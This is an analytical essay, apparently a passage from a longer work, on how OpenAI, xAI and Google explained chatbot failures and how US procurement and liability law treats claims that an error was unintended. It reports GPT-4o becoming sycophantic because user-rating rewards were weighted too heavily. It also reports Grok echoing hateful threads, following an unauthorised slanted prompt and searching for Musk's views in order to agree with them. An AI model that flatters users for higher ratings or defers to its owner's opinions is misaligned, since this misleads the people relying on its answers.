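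OpenAI explained the failure twice. It wrote in a short post on 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and "did not fully account for" how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Raghavan had used almost the same words about Gemini.

The longer post, on 2 May, explains that the model writes responses, OpenAI scores them with a set of reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

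An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings make up a quarter of the total, the frank answer wins by 0.80 to about 0.68. If they make up half, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.70. Two changes that each added a quarter to the user ratings' share would look harmless when tested separately, but together they would make the flattering answer win. OpenAI similarly reported that each of its changes had looked beneficial by itself.

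This could happen without anyone at OpenAI wanting flattery. Google could have kept its diversity tuning and exempted historical requests, but OpenAI had no particular group of requests to exempt, because it was using a poor measure of a good answer. Still, OpenAI chose that measure and how much weight to give it. People predictably give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, so OpenAI should have tested for flattery before the launch.

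### The testers' doubts

Unlike Raghavan's post, OpenAI's second post describes what the company knew before the launch. Some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while and its published rules for its models discouraged it. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve launches tracked sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the update. OpenAI gave more weight to the trial results than to the testers' concerns, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

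The trial was a poor check because flattery can make people like a chatbot, just as testers looking for variety might have approved of Gemini's images of soldiers.

The people who approved the update knew that experienced colleagues had doubts, but the doubts were vague. "Something feels off" could describe almost any fault, so OpenAI was probably negligent about the flattery rather than reckless. On the public record, OpenAI comes closer to recklessness than Google, because it admits overruling its testers. But this does not show that OpenAI was more careless, because Google has never said what its own testers thought.

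The first post mentioned none of this, so readers could easily have assumed that nobody at OpenAI had noticed anything wrong. Willison (2025) called that post "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage. A company's first explanation can therefore be true and omit the fact that matters most in judging how much blame the company deserves. OpenAI supplied that fact three days later, but Google had not supplied the equivalent fact about Gemini six months after Raghavan's post.

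OpenAI was also fairly quick to correct the model. By Sunday 27 April it had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed ChatGPT's written instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also admitted that it hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle.

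### An insider acting without permission

On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok, which answers users publicly on X, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, such as one about a baseball player's salary. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives along with users' messages. The change directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic". xAI said that this violated its policies and values, but did not say what had happened to whoever was responsible.

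In one respect, this explanation is a larger concession than the others. If someone directed Grok to give a particular political response, the slant was deliberate, even if that person didn't expect it to appear in answers about baseball. xAI denied only that it had authorised the slant. On French's account of corporate intention, that denial could be enough, because an edit that bypasses a company's decision procedures isn't the company's act.

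Even so, xAI decided who could edit the instructions and how easily they could avoid a review, so it has to explain that access even if it didn't intend the edit. It also had warning of the danger, because in February Grok had briefly ignored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had made an unapproved change to the prompt. Less than three months later, xAI still hadn't fixed this weakness properly.

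Who made the change also matters. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide* suggests it may have been Musk. The day before, he had shared a post claiming that a row of crosses in South Africa stood for murdered white farmers, and Grok had told users that they stood for farmers of any race. Gizmodo concedes that there is no proof and that staff may have made the change to please him. If Musk did order the change, it would be strange to call it unauthorised. xAI could address the suspicion by letting an independent auditor see who made and approved the edit, without exposing a junior employee to the public.

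Grok stopped bringing up the subject within a few hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, but xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, and someone deleted many of Grok's replies on the subject. xAI then promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks on changes to them, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

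NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that Grok also engaged in Holocaust denial that month and that xAI blamed the unauthorised modification. It isn't obvious why an instruction about South Africa would cause this, and the exact wording of the change would help to show whether it did.

### Old instructions with unexpected effects

On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" on X. Late on 11 July, xAI apologised for Grok's "horrific behavior" in a statement that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. According to xAI, an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July changed code upstream of Grok, unexpectedly restoring instructions that the company no longer used. The update was live for 16 hours.

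xAI said that it had experimented with the instructions, including by removing parts of them, and had traced the posts to three lines. One told Grok that it wasn't afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. xAI concluded that these lines made Grok reinforce whatever a user had already expressed, including hate speech. If someone tagged Grok in an antisemitic thread, for example, matching the tone meant sounding antisemitic.

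xAI is describing two errors here. Bringing back old instructions by mistake comes fairly close to an accident. But somebody had written those instructions on purpose, apparently without considering what they would do in a thread full of extremists. That resembles Google's failure with historical requests.

The accident is also a weaker explanation than it seems, because xAI was deliberately giving Grok similar instructions at the time. By 6 July, xAI had told Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers, according to The Decoder, and NPR reports that xAI removed the directive on 8 July. Fortune (2025) quotes Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of the nonprofit CivAI, who dated a change in the system prompt to 7 July. The directive isn't among the three lines that xAI blamed. If Grok would have produced the same posts with the directive but without those lines, xAI's explanation would be wrong.

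Outsiders can partly test such claims by rerunning a model with its old instructions. The New York Times did this with 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. It concluded that xAI had systematically pushed Grok's answers to the right, The Decoder reports. In June, Musk had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" for saying that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier, and had promised to fix it. This is good evidence of deliberate slant in Grok's ordinary political answers, but it doesn't show that anyone wanted Grok to praise Hitler. Google's critics need to make the same distinction between Gemini's ordinary pictures and its historical ones.

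xAI blamed Grok's instructions, not the underlying model. But on 12 July Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt and that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative. Both explanations can be true. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that such models first learn from unfiltered online data and that xAI's changes appeared to have encouraged Grok to reproduce toxic content. xAI controlled both the model and the instructions, which on this view brought out toxic material the model already contained.

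### Control, care and evidence

The four explanations point to different people and different precautions, and different evidence could disprove them.

| Explanation | Who had control | Care owed | Evidence that could disprove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: a legitimate aim applied too broadly | Whoever approved the tuning and its scope | Try requests to which the aim doesn't apply | Messages showing that staff wanted the historical pictures |
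| OpenAI: a signal that rewarded the wrong thing | Whoever chose the signals and approved the launch | Test for behaviour that the signal might reward by mistake | The same flattery in a model trained with the old signals |
| xAI in May: an unauthorised insider | The insider, and whoever decided who could edit the prompt | Make it impossible for one person to change the prompt alone | Records showing that someone with authority approved the change |
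| xAI in July: instructions with unexpected effects | Whoever wrote the lines and released the update | Test the complete instructions on hostile threads | The same posts from Grok without the three lines |

In every case the company holds most of the evidence. Blaming an insider is especially convenient for a company because it shifts blame for the content to one person, and outsiders can't check the claim without internal records. Outsiders can replay old instructions to test what they did, but this doesn't show why anyone wrote them.

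### Repeated failures as evidence of disregard

xAI called the July posts an isolated incident, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. They came less than two months after the "white genocide" replies and less than five after the change that Babuschkin had blamed on an employee. The company's defenders could reply that developers change chatbots constantly, and that such systems can fail in unrelated ways.

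The reply has some merit. Suppose a careful company makes 100 changes a year, each with a 1% chance of causing a scandal. It would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of at least one scandal that year, and about a 26% chance of two or more. Even careful companies would therefore sometimes have to explain themselves twice in a year, and we can't learn much from counting failures unless we also know how many changes a company made. But the company decides how often to change its product and how much to test each change. If it knows that its pace will probably cause at least one scandal a year, it can't claim that it expected none, even if it didn't foresee the particular failure.

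A second failure is much stronger evidence of disregard if it has the same cause as the first. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without approval in both February and May. A company that cared about the problem would have made such changes difficult after February. Even if xAI told the truth about the insider in May, the repetition suggests that it hadn't taken the danger seriously enough.

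The July failure had a different cause, an official update that brought back old instructions. A rule against unapproved edits wouldn't necessarily have stopped that, so the failure doesn't prove that xAI broke its promise to add checks. Its promise of round-the-clock monitoring is more relevant. xAI says it noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July and began investigating immediately, yet the update stayed live until about 3 p.m. Pacific time. Either the monitoring team was slow to grasp how serious the posts were, or it lacked the authority to switch Grok off.

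On 15 July, xAI had to explain a further fault, in its newest model, Grok 4. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that when users asked Grok for its opinion, it inferred that it should agree with xAI or Musk and searched for Musk's views. The Independent's *What you need to know about Grok and the controversies surrounding it* describes it doing this for a question about the Middle East that didn't mention Musk. This could have happened without anyone instructing Grok to do it, which supports the view that these systems fail in unrelated ways.

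All four faults favoured Musk, his opinions or the political right. This is weak evidence of a common cause, because four unrelated faults would all favour the same side by chance 1 time in 8, and journalists may have paid most attention to faults that fitted a story about Musk. The replayed instructions are better evidence of what xAI wanted.

Grok's later answers also show how hard it is to infer a company's aims from its model's outputs. In June 2026 The Washington Post put political questions to several chatbots. According to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, Grok gave only left-leaning arguments in 40% of its answers and only right-leaning ones in 33%, although its makers had marketed it as "anti-woke". Someone judging by those figures alone would have wrongly concluded that the company wanted a left-leaning chatbot.

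A company's response to a failure can also show disregard. In late December 2025, Grok produced sexualised images of children at users' request. A post on Grok's profile said "I deeply regret" one of these images, but xAI didn't immediately respond to questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk company bot apologizes for sharing sexualized images of children* (2026). This failure wasn't political, so it isn't evidence of slant. But a chatbot can't be answerable for its own safeguards, and the public can't learn from an apology in its name who at xAI decided what it would refuse.

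### Google's later statements

Google has also faced new accusations of slant. In March 2026, the author Wynton Hall told Fox News that he had asked Gemini which US senators had made statements that violated its hate speech policies, and that it had named several Republicans and no Democrats. A Google spokesperson replied that Gemini's responses, like those of all chatbots, "aren't always perfect", and that surveys showed it to be among the least biased models, according to Fox News' *Google Gemini declares only GOP senators violate hate speech policy*. The Washington Post's test partly supports Google, since Gemini presented both sides in 93% of its answers. But the spokesperson did not explain Hall's result. Saying that chatbots are imperfect could account for any bad answer, so no evidence could disprove it.

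In October 2026, Google's AI Mode, a chatbot in its search engine, told users that Trump had won the 2016 and 2024 presidential elections. When asked about 2020, which Joe Biden won, it referred them to the official results. This time, critics suspected Google of favouring Republicans. *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election* (Bickerton, 2026) reports that Google blamed a "technology gap" and appears to have fixed the fault.

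Because the Gemini pictures and the missing election result offended opposite political sides, they don't suggest a consistent political aim. They could still share a cause if Google tunes its products to avoid whatever criticism it fears most at the time. The refusal to name Biden also resembles the excessive caution that Raghavan admitted in 2024, so Google may have repeated a fault it already knew about. The "technology gap" explanation doesn't settle whether it did. A convincing explanation would have to show why AI Mode could name the winners of the 2016 and 2024 elections but not the winner in 2020.

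## What an admission of error does under legal rules

A company's statement that it didn't intend a result matters in law only if the relevant rule depends on intent. Executive Order 14319, which Donald Trump signed on 23 July 2025, is a good test because it cites images like Gemini's and has one clause about intent and others that don't mention it. The order governs what federal agencies may buy, so Google can still tune the public version of Gemini as it likes. But Google also supplies agencies with a platform called Gemini for Government.

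### How the order describes Gemini

The order, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), doesn't name Google. It refers to a "major AI model" that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings because it was "trained to prioritize DEI requirements at the cost of accuracy". (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion.)

That phrase may describe how the system behaved, putting variety ahead of accuracy whenever the two conflicted. Google has more or less conceded this. Or it may mean that Google's staff saw the conflict and chose variety. That is incompatible with Google's account, because staff who failed to allow for an exception did not consider and reject it. The order is not evidence of what Google's staff were thinking.

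The order's definition of DEI also covers more than false history. It includes the "distortion of factual information about race or sex", which fits the pictures of soldiers, and the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs", which could include varying the people in pictures of dog walkers. Raghavan apologised for the soldiers but defended the variety, so on that reading he defended part of what the order condemns.

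### The two principles and a repeat of the failure

Under the order, agencies may buy only large language models "developed in accordance with" two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires models to be nonpartisan tools that don't "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers also must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user prompted those judgments or can readily see them. This intent clause is the only part of the two principles that mentions intent.

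Suppose an employee of a federal museum uses Gemini for Government to generate a picture of the delegates signing the Constitution in 1787, and several of them appear as Black or Asian women. Google replies, truthfully, that it had tuned the system for variety and hadn't intended to falsify history.

Saying the error was unintended doesn't help Google under the truth-seeking principle, because the picture is inaccurate whatever Google intended. The duty to prioritise historical accuracy isn't limited to factual questions, so it would apply even if Google argued that someone who requests a picture isn't seeking "factual information". Google could also argue that the order concerns how companies develop models, and that every model makes mistakes. That is a good defence of a single inaccurate picture, but a poor one of an instruction that regularly alters historical scenes.

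Google's reply isn't a defense under the ban on manipulating responses either. A model has no intentions, so "manipulate" presumably describes what happens to the response. If software adds ethnic terms that the user never typed, an agency could call that manipulation without showing that anyone wanted a false picture.

The reply addresses only the intent clause, and it may fail even there. Google intended the variety, so if an agency regards "pictures should show a range of people" as an ideological judgment, Google encoded that judgment on purpose. Google would have to answer that it was serving users around the world and had no ideological aim.

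Google could also satisfy the intent clause by publishing the instruction where users would easily find it. The clause therefore prohibits only slant that is both deliberate and secret, so a developer that openly seeks a slant or never noticed one can comply. Either developer would still have to meet the standard of historical accuracy.

The order may not cover the museum's picture. It applies to language models, defined as models that generate natural-language responses, and leaves other kinds of AI to later guidance. Its most prominent example is therefore an image failure, which its rules don't directly govern. If a language model rewrote the employee's request, an agency could apply the principles to that model, but only if it knew about the rewriting.

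### Documentation and the chance to correct

Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies spend money, issued the guidance on 11 December 2025 as memorandum M-26-04. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) tells agencies to put the two principles into new contracts for language models and to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. Its version of the neutrality principle leaves out the words "such as DEI". Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) compares the memo to how the government would handle high-risk contracts.

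Under the memo, every vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, resources for users, and a way to report outputs that break the principles. An agency can also ask for the system prompt, details of training that affects accuracy, results of bias tests, and any changes a reseller has made. This information would be the most useful for detecting a hidden diversity instruction. A published summary can reveal one too, as OpenAI's did for DALL-E 3, but the memo doesn't specify how detailed the summary must be.

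For image tools, agencies must use the guidance "where practicable" to decide what documents to request. This is weaker than the rule for language models, and an agency could buy an image generator without learning how it varies the people it depicts.

Under the memo, agencies should write contracts that let them terminate for default if a vendor "refuses to take corrective action" after someone finds a problem. The order requires a "reasonable period to cure", after which a vendor that still doesn't comply may have to pay the cost of removing its model. Admitting the error quickly would therefore help Google more than denying intent. By switching off pictures of people and promising repairs, Google would show that it wasn't refusing to correct the fault. A vendor that denied the fault and left the tuning unchanged could lose the contract even if it never intended any slant.

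Intent and knowledge matter more if a vendor has told an agency that its model complies. The False Claims Act penalises companies that knowingly make false claims for federal money, and "knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. The falsehood must also be material to payment, and Vought tells agencies to identify the documentation requirements as material. An honest mistake would be a good defence at first, but once the vendor had admitted the fault, it could no longer safely certify that the same model complied. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) warns vendors of "legal exposure" as well as termination.

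### The contract clause of 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use, wrote the most important contract terms. Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025) reports that 43 agencies had signed up to GSA's AI deals by December 2025, some of which cost a dollar or less. GSA published a draft clause in March 2026, a revised draft in June and a final version on 28 September.

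| | March draft | June draft | September clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's duty | Make "commercial efforts to ensure" that the model follows the principles | "Ensure" that it does | Use "reasonable efforts" to make it accurate and objective |
| Ideological content | No intentional encoding of partisan or ideological judgments | No manipulation in favour of "ideological dogma", with a list of ways it might get in | No express ban |
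| Removal costs after termination | Vendor pays reasonable costs | Vendor pays only if it fails to fix the fault after written notice, up to a cap | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

The June draft was the strictest. Vendors could no longer excuse a failure by citing a supplier's commercial practices, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). A vendor that had tested carefully and still missed a slant would have broken the contract. The draft gave vendors a fair chance to respond, because GSA had to explain the basis for its finding, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes.

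The final clause tests whether the vendor made "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" the model to respond to factual requests and to prioritise accuracy, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. This is close to a negligence test. If Gemini's failure happened again under this clause, Google's denial of intent would be almost irrelevant, but records showing that it had tested the model on historical requests would help it a great deal. An admission of poor testing like Brin's would be close to conceding the breach. The clause omits the word "historical", which came before "accuracy" in the order, but a false picture of 1787 would still be inaccurate.

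The clause can also require a vendor to admit an error. According to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, vendors must notify the government within 72 hours of gaining "actual knowledge" of a material violation. Google acknowledged its inaccurate pictures about a day after complaints began to spread, so it would probably have met a similar deadline in 2024. But a vendor that seldom tests its model will rarely gain actual knowledge of a violation, so the deadline gives it no reason to look for faults.

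A reseller may be held responsible for tuning that it didn't choose. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) warns that contractors remain responsible for meeting the requirements even when they don't control the underlying model. A reseller could truthfully say that it neither intended nor knew about a slant, but the agency could reply that the reseller should have got better information from the developer.

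The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. GSA planned to add it to its main government-wide schedule of contracts on 6 November and then begin formal rulemaking, according to Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Its terms could therefore still change.

### Enforcement and the charge of politics

The administration has given little sign that it enforces the principles evenly. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) writes that civil society groups, including her own, told OMB that Grok broke the order by promoting claims of a "white genocide" and casting doubt on the Holocaust. She reports that by late March 2026 the administration had taken no action and was expanding Grok's use. The White House's science and technology director had told senators that the repercussions for selling the government a model that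 wasn't truth-seeking were "pretty harsh".

xAI had blamed Grok's South Africa posts on an unauthorised change. Under truth-seeking, that explanation is no more of a defence than Google's was, so the lack of action looks inconsistent. There is one possible answer, since agencies may use a version of Grok that behaves differently from the one on X. Hickok acknowledges that the public can't see what vendors supply to the government or the results of any tests.

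Existing contracts may also explain some of the delay. Agencies have to add the principles to older contracts only "to the extent practicable", or at the latest before extending them. Hickok calls this a "massive loophole", because most leading developers already had contracts. xAI signed an 18-month deal in September 2025 at 42 cents per agency. GSA did end an agreement with another developer, Anthropic, but ExecutiveGov's *GSA Issues Draft AI Contract Terms* (2026) attributes that to a dispute over limits on how the government could use its model, so it isn't an example of the principles being enforced.

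Critics also object that nobody can apply the terms consistently. Hickok argues that language models have no mechanism for determining what is factual. This objection to the rule goes too far, because an agency can check a model's answers against reliable sources even if the model can't. Her complaint about self-assessment is stronger, because the memo relies on vendors to supply their own evaluations. A vendor that tests only for too little variety could report excellent results for a system like Gemini's.

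Ideology is harder to define than historical accuracy. The order treats "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as part of DEI, although an agency might need accurate information on both. A model that summarised the research fairly would follow one principle but risk a complaint under the other. The order also names only one side's ideas as dogma. According to Axios, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had said the order was mainly aimed at DEI. Such a list is itself a political judgment, although a government can reasonably refuse to buy propaganda.

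Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also criticised parts of the June draft, and *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists the principles among the disputed terms. Jessica Tillipman, a government contracts expert at George Washington University, welcomed their removal from most of the final clause. She called the requirement "unworkable" both technically and contractually in FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*.

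The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told FedScoop that she didn't know exactly what the phrase meant and worried that officials could use it to reject content they disliked. The phrase doesn't refer to intent, so a vendor that offended officials by accident would face the same risk as one that did so deliberately.

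### Negligence, product liability and deception

Outside federal contracts, a user would have to sue under ordinary law. American courts let a plaintiff use a company's own public statements against it, so Raghavan's post could serve as evidence even though he wrote it as an apology.

In a negligence case, the admission would mostly hurt Google. The user would have to show that Google failed to take reasonable care and that this caused harm. Lack of intent is not a defence to negligence, although it could help Google avoid punitive damages, which usually require malice or something close to recklessness. The user would have most trouble showing a harm that counts, because negligence law mainly covers physical injury and property damage, and covers emotional harm only in limited circumstances. A false belief about 1943, or offence at a picture, would rarely be enough.

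Strict product liability removes the need to prove carelessness in some cases, but many American courts still ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided a foreseeable danger. The admission would again hurt Google, because "should clearly not show a range" suggests that an exception for historical requests was an obvious alternative. But this law also mainly covers injury and property damage, and courts have resisted applying it to information. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people fell seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that the ideas and expression in the book weren't a product. A picture of a soldier seems to be expression at least as much as the contents of that book were.

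The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product, including free software supplied in the course of business. It applies only to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, so it doesn't cover Gemini's 2024 pictures. A claimant must prove that a defect caused damage, but not that the company was at fault. An admission of error would help prove the defect, and a court could presume the defect if the company refused to disclose evidence when ordered to. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of personal data. Under its preamble, discrimination alone doesn't create liability, and information isn't a product. Inaccurate or offensive pictures would therefore rarely qualify.

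Consumer deception law fits the complaint better because it doesn't require an injury of this kind. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the main federal rule, asks whether a statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. A promise of accurate history could be deceptive if the company had hidden an instruction that made its historical pictures unreliable, but an inaccurate or offensive picture isn't necessarily deceptive.

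An honest admission could help Google here by correcting what users believed about the product. But if Google had later restored the feature with the same fault, a regulator could have quoted Raghavan's standard for historical pictures as a misleading claim, whatever Google intended.

### Congress's demands for Google's records

Congress tried to obtain internal records that could show what Google intended. On 2 March 2024, Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, relied on a February 2023 subpoena to demand documents from Google's parent company, Alphabet, about Gemini's "creation, training, and deployment" (House Judiciary Committee, 2024). The deadline for handing over communications with the federal government was 17 March, according to Mediaite's *Jim Jordan Vows To Get To The Bottom Of ‘Woke’ Google AI* (2024). NewsBusters, a conservative outlet, reported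 in *Jordan Tells Google Parent Co. to Provide Info* (2024) that the committee also wanted to interview Gemini's senior director of product and the director of Google's Responsible Innovation team.

Records of Gemini's creation and deployment could include the tuning instructions, the test results and any warnings. But Jordan was investigating whether the Biden administration had pressed technology companies to censor speech. Google could have intended the false pictures without any government pressure, or written its diversity instruction under pressure without foreseeing those pictures. Even a full answer to the committee's question might therefore leave Google's intentions unclear.

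The committee subpoenaed Alphabet again on 6 March 2025. Goba (2025), in *House Republicans subpoena Google and YouTube parent*, reports that the committee sought communications from or about the executive branch. That request was narrower than the demand for records of how Google built Gemini. The senators who wrote to Pichai in June 2024 had asked a more useful question, what Google knew before the release, but a letter from individual senators doesn't compel an answer. No published record from these inquiries has settled whether Google intended the pictures, or whether anyone who approved the launch had understood a warning about them.
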